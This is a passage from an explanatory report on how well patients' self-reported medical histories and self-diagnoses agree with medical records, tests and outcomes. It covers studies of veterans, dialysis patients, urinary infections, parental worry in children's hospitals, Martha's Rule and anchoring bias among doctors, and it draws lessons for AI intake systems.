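Kappa also tends towards zero when a condition is rare. For that reason, *Challenges of self-reported medical conditions and electronic medical records* (Smith, Chu and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study of 37,798 members of the same military cohort, used *positive agreement* instead. This compares the list of people who reported a condition with the list of people whose medical records show it. It is twice the number of people on both lists divided by the combined length of the two lists. If two lists of 50 people share 25 names, positive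 agreement is 50%. *Negative agreement* is the same calculation for people without the condition.

Among the veterans, positive agreement ranged from 6.4% for hepatitis other than types B and C to 56.3% for high blood pressure, with diabetes at 42.3%. The study's design explains part of the low figure for diabetes. The surveys ended in 2016 but the records ran to September 2020, so a veteran who developed diabetes in 2018 counted as a disagreement. A single diagnostic code anywhere in the record also counted as a case. But late diagnoses can't fully explain the low figure, because positive agreement fell when the researchers counted only diagnoses made before the survey.

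### What a yes and a no are worth

Negative agreement was above 90% for 31 of the 39 conditions in the veterans' study. In 2008, Smith and colleagues concluded from similar results that self-reports may be enough to rule out a past condition. That conclusion seems too generous for rare conditions. The records listed a stroke for 1,795 of the veterans, but by the published figures only about 290 of them reported one. Negative agreement for stroke was still 99% because almost everyone in the study had no stroke in either source.

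If the records are right, a veteran's report of a stroke was strong evidence of one, with a likelihood ratio of about 23, but a report of no stroke was very weak evidence against one, with a ratio of about 0.84. An intake system that treats "no" as settling the question would make a serious mistake with someone whose records list a stroke.

A yes can also mislead when the condition is rare. Of the 6,675 veterans who reported rheumatoid arthritis, an immune disease, only about 6% had it in their records, even though a yes had a likelihood ratio of about 7. In two other studies cited by Carey and colleagues, record reviews confirmed 19% and 32% of such reports. Many of the patients whose records didn't confirm the disease probably had a more common joint problem, so they could have been right that their joints hurt even if they misnamed the condition.

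### Why agreement varies

Doctors diagnose diabetes by clear criteria, and patients live with the diagnosis every day, measuring their blood sugar and taking drugs that, as Eze-Nliam and colleagues point out, have no other use. Angina drugs, by contrast, may also treat high blood pressure, so patients who take them can easily be unsure what they are for.

Patients get fewer reminders of other conditions. Sridharan and colleagues suggest that people with mild lung disease may dismiss it as a smoker's cough or not know they have it. Patients may also know their illness by a different name. Carey and colleagues give the example of a patient who has heard of "COPD" (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) and so says no when asked about "emphysema".

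Patients may fail to report a condition because they never knew they had it. Ten of the 42 coronary patients whose notes recorded a heart attack did not report one. Eze-Nliam and colleagues think that some of these patients may never have understood what their heart scans had shown. If so, those patients had not forgotten the heart attack, and better questions would not have led them to report it.

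The wording of a question can produce disagreement by itself. All 121 men in the Australian study had had surgery for prostate cancer, but only 31 answered yes to "Do you have cancer?" Sheriffdeen and colleagues suggest that the men thought the operation had removed the cancer. For many of them "no" may well have been the correct answer, and "Have you ever had cancer?" would have been a better question. The dialysis study's questionnaire had no item for stroke, so patients had to write it in, which probably helps explain the kappa of 0.34.

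Timing also affects how well patients' reports match their records. Among the coronary patients, agreement between the admission note and the questionnaire on angina was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.09). Doctors usually wrote the note soon after the patient arrived, while patients filled in the questionnaire an average of 1.7 days later, often after treatment had eased the pain. Thirty-two patients had angina recorded in the note but did not report it on the questionnaire.

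Whether patients report more arthritis and depression than their records list depends on whose records the researchers used. In the dialysis unit, 72 patients reported arthritis, but the records listed it for 22. Family doctors treat most arthritis and depression, so hospital records may omit both. The veterans' records listed depression for 39.5% of patients, while only 26.5% reported it.

### Medicines and family history

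In the Taiwan study, people's reports matched their insurance claims better for medicines (overall kappa 0.64) than for diagnoses (0.43). Kappa was 0.85 for diabetes drugs, 0.72 for blood pressure drugs, 0.44 for both cholesterol and gout drugs, and 0.38 for asthma drugs, the lowest. About four in five people with a claim for diabetes drugs reported taking them, compared with one in three for asthma drugs.

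The interview may have lowered these figures. Interviewers asked about treatment only when someone had reported the disease, so a person who used an inhaler but did not think of their condition as asthma had no chance to mention it. A system that asks only about medicines for the diagnoses on a patient's list would have the same weakness. The claims are also an imperfect standard, since they show what a doctor prescribed but not whether the patient took it.

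Family history appears to be less dependable. Eze-Nliam and colleagues cite a study of more than 36,000 people that compared several self-reported cardiovascular risk factors with medical records. Agreement was lowest for a family history of heart attack. Medical records are a particularly weak standard for family history because doctors usually learn about relatives' illnesses from the patient, so low agreement may mean that the same person gave different answers on different days. Patients are also repeating what someone else told them, and "my father had a bad heart" could refer to a heart attack, a faulty valve or an irregular heartbeat.

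### How memory fails

*Forgetting, Fabricating, and Telescoping* (Barsky, 2002) describes several ways patients misremember illness. Patients forget past symptoms and events, and they merge similar episodes into one general memory. They may also fabricate without lying, by sincerely remembering symptoms or events that never happened. Telescoping is misdating an event, typically as more recent than it was. How patients feel now and what they believe about their illness can also affect what they remember.

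Telescoping could change the result of a clinical score. PEN-FAST, the penicillin allergy rule, adds two points for a reaction within the past five years. Suppose a woman needed treatment for a penicillin rash seven years ago and had no severe symptoms. She scores 1, which is low risk. If she remembers the rash as four years old, she scores 3 and is no longer low risk, even though the rest of her history is accurate.

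Patients may not reliably report even a painful illness. Gout causes sudden, severe attacks, but the kappa for self-reported gout in Taiwan was only 0.48, and Wu and colleagues suggest that patients have trouble recalling a condition that comes and goes. Acute illness, stress and some medicines can also interfere with recall. This is a problem for triage, because they affect the patients whose histories a clinician needs quickly.

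Discounting what patients say because they are older would be a mistake. In Taiwan, the odds that a person's report of a diagnosis disagreed with their insurance claims were 5.75 times as high for people aged 50 or over as for people under 30. But older people have more illnesses, and so more chances for disagreement, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose with age for most items. Among the coronary patients, neither age nor scores on a short cognitive test had a clear effect on agreement, though the study excluded people whose dementia prevented them from answering reliably. More education was associated with better agreement in both studies.

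Some errors are predictable. On average, the veterans reported weights about 5 to 6 pounds lower than those in their records, and heights about a tenth of an inch greater.

### What patients choose not to say

Patients may remember their history and still not answer truthfully. Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked 4,510 US adults in two online surveys whether they had ever withheld any of seven kinds of information from a clinician (*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, 2018). Most had withheld at least one, particularly when they disagreed with the clinician's advice or had not understood the instructions. They often did so because they did not want to be judged or told how harmful their behaviour was. The samples were not random, so the surveys can't establish an exact national rate.

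*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, from the same project, lists smoking and not taking medicine as prescribed as examples of what the surveys covered. The second example shows a weakness in every comparison of patients' accounts with their records. If a patient has stopped taking a tablet but tells the doctor otherwise, the patient's account and the record will agree, but both will be wrong. A doctor who sees no improvement might then raise the dose.

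Patients' notes can also omit things that they tell someone else. Three of the coronary patients reported cocaine use on the research questionnaire, but their notes did not mention it. They may have hidden it from the admitting doctor, or the doctor may not have asked or written it down. The omission could affect treatment. Eze-Nliam and colleagues note that doctors generally avoid beta-blockers, a standard treatment for acute coronary syndrome, when cocaine has caused the heart trouble.

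### When the record is wrong

Two records of the same patient can disagree. Sheriffdeen and colleagues compared the medical charts of 201 men with the diagnostic codes that their hospitals had submitted. Chronic lung disease appeared in the charts of 26 men but in none of the codes. For diabetes, the patients' own answers agreed with the codes more closely (kappa 0.81) than the charts did (kappa 0.61). The samples differed in size and the confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't prove that the patients were more accurate than the charts, but they give little reason to assume that the patients were less accurate.

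Incomplete records can make patients look wrong. Of the veterans Carey and colleagues studied, 10.2% reported a bladder infection, but only 1.4% had one in their Veterans Health Administration records. Adding records from the military health system raised the recorded share to 7.4% and positive agreement from 8.8% to 30.6%, though the patients' answers stayed the same. In Smith and colleagues' study, positive agreement for high blood pressure was 32% among people who had served for up to five years and 63% among those who had served for 16 or more, probably because longer service gave military doctors more opportunity to record the diagnosis.

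Records also contain false entries. Wu and colleagues explain that a doctor in Taiwan might enter a diagnosis they were only considering, to get paid. The claims database kept only the first three diagnoses from an outpatient visit, so it could also omit a real one.

Patients who read their medical notes often report mistakes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients at three US health systems. Of the nearly 23,000 who had read a note, about one in five reported a mistake, and about two in five of those considered it serious. The most serious mistakes often concerned diagnoses, past history, and medicines or allergies. Only about a fifth of the patients contacted replied, and those who had found an error may have been more likely to reply. Some of the reported mistakes may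 also have been misunderstandings by the patient.

When patients' reports and insurance claims disagree, a third source can sometimes help show which is more accurate, and it isn't always the same one. In Taiwan, 11.6% of people reported abnormal blood fats and 6.9% had the diagnosis in their claims. A separate national survey that tested people's blood found high cholesterol in 10% to 11%, which is much closer to the self-reported rate. For psychiatric disorders, the rate was 1.6% in self-reports and 6.8% in claims. The claims were closer to an earlier survey that used diagnostic interviews, which found anxiety disorders alone in 7.75% of people. These comparisons cover whole populations, so they can't establish which source was right about any one patient.

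Sridharan and colleagues instead checked whether patients' answers and medical records predicted death. Over the next 18 months, 58 of the 282 dialysis patients died. A score from the patients' answers predicted these deaths about as well as a standard score from their records, and the two together did better than either alone. After adjustment for age and some other conditions, patients who reported arthritis had more than twice the odds of dying, even though most of them had no arthritis in their records. The questionnaire may have added information because it also asked whether each illness limited the patient's activities, which frail patients can report even if they are wrong about the diagnosis.

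Much of a typical record began as something the patient said. A junior doctor had taken the history in 54 of the 62 coronary cases, and the notes on angina, smoking and cocaine recorded the patient's answers. When a patient disagrees with such a note, the patient may have given different answers on different days. Overriding the later answer because it contradicts the record would favor the older self-report.

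### Do people tell a computer more?

Many people expect patients to be more candid with a machine because it will not judge them. Some participants in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI support for healthier habits, said they told an AI diary things they would not normally feel comfortable telling other people. One did not want to "bother" friends with them. The review *Tools for the identification of victims of domestic abuse and modern slavery* describes seven studies suggesting that people may disclose stigmatised matters, such as partner violence, more readily when questioned by computer.

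*Effect of data-collection method on reporting of common mental disorder symptoms* (Simms, Kanengoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that screened 1,240 health workers in Zimbabwe. On some days, participants heard recorded questions through headphones and answered on a tablet. On others, they filled in a paper form and handed it to a research assistant, who scored it on the spot. Among those who had ever had a partner, about 41% reported partner violence on the tablet and about 21% on paper. The tablet made no clear difference to reports of anxiety or of the most severe violence.

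The trial's two groups differed mainly in whether someone nearby would read their answers. Neither group had to answer another person aloud, so the trial did not compare a computer with a conversation. A chatbot that passes everything to the patient's doctor might not provide the same sense of privacy as the trial's computer.

The method of asking may matter less for ordinary diagnoses. In *Mode Effects on Self-Reported Health*, Liang, Al Baghal and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 1,779 people in Britain whose households a 2019 survey had randomly assigned to a web form, an interviewer or a nurse. They found no significant difference in reported diagnoses or psychological distress. However, everyone answered the distress questions privately on a screen, even with an interviewer or nurse in the room. The estimates for diagnoses were also imprecise. The odds of reporting a psychiatric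 condition on the web could have been anywhere from about a sixth of the odds with an interviewer to slightly higher than them.

Two experiments found less frankness with supposed chatbots. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), 373 people imagined a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Their average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor through a computer and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret, because many people in the online doctor group seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine. They rated their agreement that they were at 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92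 in the chatbot group. The experiment also measured only what people expected they would do, since nobody disclosed anything real.

The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Those who believed an AI chatbot would read their report wrote 228.7 characters on average, and those who expected a doctor wrote 255.6. The reports for the chatbot were also less suitable for judging urgency, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time. The researchers suspect that people give AI less detail because they doubt it can understand what is particular about their case. Some people also leave out key symptoms when they use real chatbots.

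These findings are compatible if admitting a fact and describing a symptom are different tasks. A private screen seems to help when patients are asked a yes-or-no question about something embarrassing. Describing a symptom in their own words takes more effort, and patients may put in less if they don't expect the reader to understand. So a chatbot could learn about a patient's drinking and still get a poor account of their headache. Follow-up questions may fill some of the gaps. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, mentions a small, nonrandomised study in which an AI intake tool called Spine-GPT produced more complete histories. But one health professional interviewed for *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish study, said that some patients don't answer an AI's questions properly if they think the questions are irrelevant.

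## How often are patients right about what is wrong with them?

Patients can describe every symptom accurately and still misdiagnose themselves, and how often they do so depends on the condition. Women who have had several urinary infections usually recognise a new one, but only about a third of women who buy a treatment for vaginal yeast infection have that infection alone. Patients and relatives may also notice that an illness is getting worse without knowing what it is, and researchers have begun to measure how often they are right.

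### Five beliefs and how they fared

The best evidence on urinary infection comes from *Does This Woman Have an Acute Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection?* (Bent, Nallamothu and colleagues, 2002), a review of nine studies. One study followed 172 women at a US university practice who had had more than two urinary infections in the previous year. During the study, 88 of them reported a total of 172 episodes they believed were new infections, and the researchers cultured their urine.

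Ferris, Nyirjesy and colleagues (2002) examined 95 women who were buying an over-the-counter antifungal and tested them for yeast infection. Schreiber, Hutchinson and colleagues (2004) saw 2,991 people with "sinus" headaches and compared their symptoms with the International Headache Society's criteria for migraine. Gupta, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked 40,443 US adults about food allergies and judged whether the reactions they described were convincing. Ramoska, Sacchetti and Nepp (1989) gave pregnancy tests to women in an emergency department, including some who had ruled out being pregnant.

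| Belief | Reference standard | Share who were right | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have another urinary infection" | Urine culture | 84% (likelihood ratio 4.0) | Women who did not suspect an infection had no culture |
| "I have a yeast infection" | Examination and laboratory tests | 34%, plus some of the 21% with mixed infections | Small sample, all of them buying treatment |
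| "I get sinus headaches" | Headache Society criteria | At most 12%, since 88% had migraine-type headaches | Left out people with signs of a sinus infection |
| "I have a food allergy" | A convincing description of the reaction | 57% (19% of adults reported an allergy, 10.8% convincingly) | No allergy tests |
| "I can't be pregnant" | Pregnancy test | About 90% | A later study was more reassuring |

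Only the urinary infection row has a likelihood ratio, because the studies of yeast infection, sinus headache and food allergy checked the belief only in people who held it. The share who were right would also change in another setting. For example, women who tell a chatbot "I think it's thrush" and have not yet decided to buy anything are a different group from the 95 shoppers.

The 88% figure does not apply to everyone who blames a headache on their sinuses, because Schreiber and colleagues excluded anyone with signs of infection, the people most likely to be right. Some participants were also repeating a doctor's diagnosis. Still, the result shows how an accurate observation can lead to a wrong conclusion. Most participants felt pressure or pain around the sinuses, and many had a blocked nose, all of which can occur in migraine. A system that accepts "sinus headache" might suggest a decongestant,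 while one that asks about nausea, sensitivity to light and how long the attacks last could find a treatable migraine.

Gupta and colleagues checked people's beliefs about their food allergies against those same people's descriptions of their symptoms. They counted an allergy as convincing if the reported symptoms fitted an allergic reaction, so hives after peanuts would count but bloating after milk would not. This is a sensible filter that an intake system could copy, but some of the convincing allergies would probably not be confirmed by a supervised food challenge, just as many reported penicillin allergies are not confirmed by testing.

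"I can't be pregnant" differs from the other beliefs because the patient is ruling a condition out. The belief may rest on a recent period, contraception or not having had sex, which are not equally reliable. Minnerop, Garra and colleagues (2011) concluded that a patient's history and the doctor's suspicion together can exclude pregnancy accurately, which contradicts the older study. The disagreement matters less because a pregnancy test is cheap and quick. If a doctor is about to order a scan or prescribe a drug that could harm a fetus, even a 2% chance of error would justify a test.

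### Why experience helps with one infection and not another

Women with recurrent urinary infections are confident they can recognise one. In the interviews reported in *The emotional impact of urinary tract infections in women*, some questioned the need for a test when the diagnosis seemed obvious to them, and one American participant was frustrated that she could not get a prescription by phone. The 84% figure suggests that their confidence is largely justified.

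Familiarity does not seem to help in the same way with yeast infections. In the study by Ferris and colleagues, women who had previously been diagnosed with one by a clinician were no better at diagnosing themselves than women who had not. Feedback may explain the difference. Most of the women interviewed about urinary infections had their diagnosis confirmed by a dipstick test, so they could learn which sensations went with a positive result. A woman who treats herself for yeast may never learn whether she had it. If her symptoms fade, she is likely to credit the cream, although some vaginal symptoms clear up without treatment.

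Self-treatment is common. Antifungals went on sale without a prescription in the United States in 1990. *Vaginitis*, a review of these products, cites a survey in which 73% of women with recurrent symptoms had used over-the-counter treatments to save money and avoid a doctor's visit. Soper (1995), in *Over-the-counter Antifungal Therapy*, complained that the US regulator's standards for such drugs covered safety and ease of use but not whether patients could diagnose themselves correctly.

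Later research often did not test patients' unaided beliefs. The vaginal infection studies in *Accuracy of self-diagnosis in conditions commonly managed in primary care* measured how well women could diagnose themselves using pH strips, dipsticks or other home kits. Roy, Caillouette and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Appropriate Use of Antifungal Medications*, did ask 151 women what they thought was causing their symptoms before giving them a pH device. Good results with a kit are no reason to trust a belief that someone types into a chatbot without having used one.

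Clinicians also misdiagnose yeast infections. *Rapid Molecular Diagnostics in Vulvovaginal Candidosis* reports that clinical diagnosis had a sensitivity of 70.3% and a specificity of 83.7% against microbiological tests. A positive diagnosis therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.3, about the same as a woman's own diagnosis of a recurrent urinary infection. This suggests that a clinician's opinion in the record may be no stronger evidence than some patients' self-diagnoses.

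### A recurrence, from pre-test to post-test probability

Bent and colleagues describe a 24-year-old woman who phones her doctor. For several hours it has burned when she urinates, and she has needed to go more often. She has had two urinary infections before, and this feels "just like the other ones". She has no fever, back pain or vaginal discharge.

About 5% of women her age have significant numbers of bacteria in their urine without any symptoms. Among women who see a clinician with at least one urinary symptom, the figure is about 48%, which Bent and colleagues round to 50%. Moving from 5% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19, so deciding to seek help for these symptoms is already strong evidence.

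Her statement that she recognises the infection then has a likelihood ratio of 4.0. The pre-test odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the post-test odds are 4 and the probability of infection is 80%. A positive dipstick test has a ratio of 4.2 and would bring a woman with the same symptoms to 81%, so on these figures her own recognition raises the probability about as much as a positive test.

The 50% starting point is an average. *Diagnosis of Urinary Tract Infection in Women* (2022) reports that between 25% and 88% of women with symptoms had positive cultures, depending on the study. With the same ratio of 4, a starting probability of 25% rises to 57%, and 88% rises to 97%.

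The ratio of 4.0 is shaky because it depends on an assumption. Of the 172 suspected infections, 144 had positive cultures and 28 did not. Another 84 women never reported an infection, and Bent and colleagues assumed that none of them had one because their symptoms were mild or absent and went away without treatment. Under that assumption, the sensitivity is 144 / 144, or 100%, and the false-positive rate is 28 / (28 + 84), or 25%. Dividing 100% by 25% gives 4.0.

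But 20 of those 84 women never had any symptoms, so they reveal little about how well a woman with symptoms can tell one cause from another. Without them, the false-positive rate is 28 / 92, or about 30%, and the ratio falls to 3.3. The caller's probability would then be 77% instead of 80%, which would hardly change her care.

The same assumption, that the untested women were all healthy, distorts the other ratio far more. It led Bent and colleagues to calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.0 for women who did not think they had an infection, which would mean that such a woman is never infected, whatever her symptoms. Software that copied the 0.0 from the review's table would rule out an infection whenever a patient said, "I don't think it's a UTI."

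The study has other limitations. Bent and colleagues placed it in their lowest quality category. Most of the women were white, single and highly educated, and they had had more infections than the 24-year-old caller, so she may be worse at recognising one. The study also counted a culture as positive at 100 bacterial colonies per millilitre, while the others in the review required at least 10,000. A lower threshold makes more self-diagnoses count as correct. Giesen, Cousins and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting acute uncomplicated urinary tract infection in women*, note that experts disagree on the right threshold.

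Adding the caller's symptoms to the calculation would count some of the same evidence twice, because the 50% starting point already takes her urinary symptoms into account. One study in the review gave a likelihood ratio of 24.6 for burning and frequency without vaginal discharge or irritation, and Bent and colleagues use it to reach a probability of 96%, which is probably too high. The study included women who had only vaginal complaints, and 12% of its participants had a urinary infection, so much of the 24.6 comes from telling urinary symptoms apart from vaginal ones. Multiplying by 4.0 as well would overstate the probability further, because she recognises the infection by the same burning and frequency. A program that multiplies the ratios for everything a patient mentions will repeat this error and produce probabilities that are far too extreme.

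Some answers would lower the estimate. If she mentioned vaginal discharge, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, her probability of infection would fall from 80% to about 55%, assuming that the discharge and her self-diagnosis are independent evidence. A negative dipstick has the same ratio, so it would lower her probability equally and could not rule out an infection in a woman who is sure she has one. Asking about discharge is free and can be done by phone or chatbot.

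Clinicians already use the patient's opinion in this way. *Cost-effectiveness of different strategies for diagnosis of uncomplicated urinary tract infections* used Dutch data in which a woman's history counted as positive only if she both suspected an infection and reported considerable pain on urinating. *Toward a Simple Diagnostic Index for Acute Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections* (Knottnerus, 2013) studied 196 women with painful or frequent urination and found that three questions, sometimes followed by a dipstick, were accurate enough for practical use.

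Even if the caller is right about the infection, she may be wrong about how serious it is. Pregnancy, diabetes, a urinary catheter or an abnormal urinary tract would make treatment more likely to fail, and fever or back pain could mean the infection has reached a kidney. The study of self-diagnosis did not test whether women could tell a bladder infection from a kidney infection.

### When a parent is worried

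A parent who says "something is wrong with her" can be giving useful evidence even without suggesting a diagnosis, because the parent knows how the child normally behaves and a doctor who has just met the child does not. In a 2010 review of serious infections in children, Van den Bruel, Haj-Hassan and colleagues reported a likelihood ratio of about 14 for parental concern, from a study in general practice. Few symptoms have a ratio that high. But serious infections are rare in general practice, and a ratio of 14 raises a pre-test probability of 1% to only about 13%. Most children whose parents are worried in that setting will recover without trouble, but a one in eight chance of a serious infection is ample reason to examine the child.

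Nearly every parent in an emergency department is worried, so staff at a Melbourne hospital asked a narrower question before each set of vital signs: "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" If the parent or carer said yes, staff asked further questions to check that the worry was about the child's condition. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for more than 24,000 children over 26 months.

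Of the children whose carers were worried, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. The figures for mechanical ventilation were 1.1% and 0.2%. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat* quotes Mills as saying that a worried parent's child was around four times more likely to need intensive care. That matches the raw figures, but these children were sicker in ways that staff could already measure. After adjustment for vital signs, age, triage category and other factors, the odds of intensive care were 1.72 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11), according to *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on the children's medicine website Don't Forget the Bubbles.

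The adjusted figure is more useful for a hospital that already measures vital signs, because it estimates what the parent's answer adds to them. A chatbot usually doesn't have the child's vital signs, so it would lose more by ignoring the parent. But it also deals with much healthier children than a large specialist hospital does, so the Melbourne percentages can't be applied to them.

Among the 1,898 cases with both a worried carer and an abnormal vital sign, the worry came first in only 19%, by a median of 7.3 hours. Those hours could be very important for a child with sepsis.

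How selective the caregivers were depends on whether one counts answers or people. Mills and colleagues write that under 5% of caregivers reported concerns, but the appraisal gives 4.7% as the share of *answers* that were yes. Staff recorded nearly 190,000 answers, about eight per child, and 4,721 caregivers (19.5%) said yes at least once. If a clinical AI system's users are like these caregivers, about one in five can be expected to report a concern at some point when asked the same question repeatedly.

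Several other features of the study make its result less certain. Two-thirds of eligible visits had no recorded answer, and staff may have been more likely to ask when a child looked ill. The analysis did not adjust for chronic illness, which could make parents more worried and intensive care more likely. The doctors also knew what the parents had said. If a parent's worry prompted a closer look and an earlier transfer to intensive care, the worry partly caused the outcome it was supposed to predict. In *Parents' intuition helps anticipate the severity of illness in hospitalised children* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Bernardino Oliva Fanlo, an outside expert, said that researchers should separate worries voiced before staff recorded abnormal signs from those voiced afterwards.

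Queensland has tried a similar question, asking parents whether their child's condition is worse and whether they are now more worried. Clinical Excellence Queensland's *Parental Escalation of Care for Kids* reports that 63% of care plans changed. Both questions ask about change, which a parent can observe, rather than what the parent thinks the illness is.

### What happens when families can call for a review

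In England, Martha's Rule lets patients, relatives and staff call for an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. It also requires staff to ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are better or worse. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 at the age of 13.

Patients, families and staff had made more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls by July 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives outcomes for the 13,481 calls made up to March. Reviewers judged that about a third of these calls concerned acute deterioration, but the share varied depending on who had called.

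| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff have clinical training and can see the patient's chart, which would explain their higher figure. The figure may be lower for patients than for families partly because the sickest patients are too ill to phone, so their relatives call instead.

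Among the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 (13%) led to intensive care, a specialist ward or another transfer, and 1,930 (45%) led to some other change in treatment, such as antibiotics, oxygen or a scan. In the remaining 42%, the reviewers gave advice but did not change treatment. The deterioration calls that led to a transfer or other change in treatment make up just under a fifth of all calls.

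Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration, 3,340 were about clinical matters, including 494 about medicines and 392 about delayed investigations. Another 3,360 were about communication or plans for going home. Many of these callers may have been mistaken about the danger but right that something had gone wrong with the patient's care, so the calls should not all be counted as false alarms.

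The data also include early warning scores, which hospitals calculate from measurements such as heart rate and temperature to detect deteriorating patients. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. The score was too low to trigger a review in 81% of these calls, yet 69% of the low-score calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

This is probably some evidence that families notice what the scores miss, but it is weaker than it looks. People call only when they think nobody is responding, and a patient with a high score should already have had a review, so low scores would be common among these calls even if the scores worked well for most patients. NHS England warns against using the data to compare methods of detecting deterioration. The figures also leave out patients who got worse without anyone calling, so they can't give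 the sensitivity of a family's worry.

Hospitals received only 1,180 calls under the rule in March 2026, against roughly 1.5 million admissions a month. Seven hospital trusts tried the rule in their emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026 and received 69 calls, a few of which led to urgent surgery or intensive care. Healthcare Today reports that the trusts needed no extra clinical staff, and that all emergency departments in England are to adopt the rule by March 2028. Chatbot users may not be so restrained, because typing "I'm worried" takes less nerve than calling for a second team in front of the doctors and nurses.

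### Rare diseases and long delays

People who argue for taking an unlikely self-diagnosis seriously usually cite patients with rare diseases. Jill Viles, whose story Epstein told for ProPublica in *The DIY Scientist, the Olympian, and the Mutated Gene* (2016), had wasted muscles that doctors could not explain. As a student in the 1990s she read about Emery-Dreifuss muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that weakens muscles and disturbs the heartbeat, and recognised her family in the descriptions. A neurologist told her she did not have it, but genetic testing by researchers in Italy later showed that she did. Years afterwards she saw photographs of Priscilla Lopes-Schliep, an Olympic hurdler with strikingly little fat on her limbs, and suspected that Lopes-Schliep had a related genetic condition. She was right about that too, and the discovery led to treatment for Lopes-Schliep's dangerously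 high blood fats.

Viles had evidence that a doctor could have checked. She had compared her own body with published descriptions and knew her relatives' medical histories. But journalists write about people like her because they turned out to be right. The leukaemia patient who refused treatment because he believed he had a rare complication may have been just as sure as she was.

Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays of people living with a rare disease*, asked 6,507 people with rare diseases in 41 European countries how long their diagnosis had taken. The average was 4.7 years from the first symptoms. This is good evidence that people with rare diseases often have real symptoms for years before anyone identifies the cause. Clinicians' dismissal of patients is one reason for the delays, but slow-developing diseases and shortages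 of specialists and tests would cause delays even if every doctor listened.

The surveys can't show how often patients name the right disease. Someone who waited five years for a diagnosis may have known all along that something was wrong without ever having heard of their condition. Another may have suggested six different diseases before a doctor found a seventh. People also answer after the diagnosis, when they can easily misdate the first symptom or remember an early suspicion as more definite than it was. The main problem is that the surveys included only people with a rare disease. They left out people who suspected one for years but turned out to have something common or never got an answer. Without data on those people, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for "I think I have a rare disease", so developers have little guidance on how a language model should respond to someone who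 says it.

Base rates suggest that most claims to have a rare disease will be wrong when patients first make them. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a patient's description of it has a likelihood ratio of 20, which is very good evidence for this subject. The probability rises only to about 0.2%. Now suppose the same patient has seen doctors for years, tests have excluded the common explanations, and a relative has similar symptoms. If those facts have already raised the probability to 2%, the same description raises it to 29%, and a genetic test is clearly worthwhile.

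The patient may use identical words on both occasions, but the rest of the history has changed. A system given an unlikely self-diagnosis should therefore check what doctors have already ruled out, by which tests, and whether anyone in the family has been ill in the same way. Years of being told "no" are weak evidence by themselves, because this also happens to people who are wrong. To measure how often such patients are right, researchers would have to record people's suspicions when they first voice them and then follow everyone, including those who turn out to be mistaken.

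## How do clinicians go wrong when they believe or doubt a patient?

A clinician who accepts a patient's explanation too readily may stop looking for other causes, and one who ignores or doubts the patient may miss a serious illness. Researchers can measure the first mistake fairly directly, because hospital records list the tests doctors ordered. Evidence on doubt comes mostly from the wording of clinical notes, which is a much less reliable sign of what doctors believed.

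### A diagnosis in the triage note

When a patient arrives at a US veterans' emergency department, a nurse asks why they have come and enters a short reason for the visit before a doctor sees them. For a breathless patient with heart failure, the entry might be "SOB" (shortness of breath) or "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure). In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) used this difference to look for anchoring. They analysed 108,019 visits to 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018 by patients with diagnosed heart failure who came in short of breath. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of these visits.

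Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but a clot in the lung, which may be fatal, can cause it too. The researchers therefore compared how often doctors tested for a clot. They adjusted for age, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, a fast heartbeat and the severity of the heart failure, among other things. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so the results don't simply reflect some doctors ordering more tests than others.

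| Adjusted result | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had BNP, a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Patients whose entries mentioned heart failure had about as many clots within 30 days as the others (last row of the table), even though they had usually had heart failure for longer and had fewer risk factors for a clot. Testing them less would have made sense if they had also had fewer clots, but the mention of heart failure had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a clot, so it gave doctors no good reason to test less. Diagnosis also seems to have been delayed, since doctors found only about 7% of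 these patients' clots in the emergency department, compared with 21% for the other patients.

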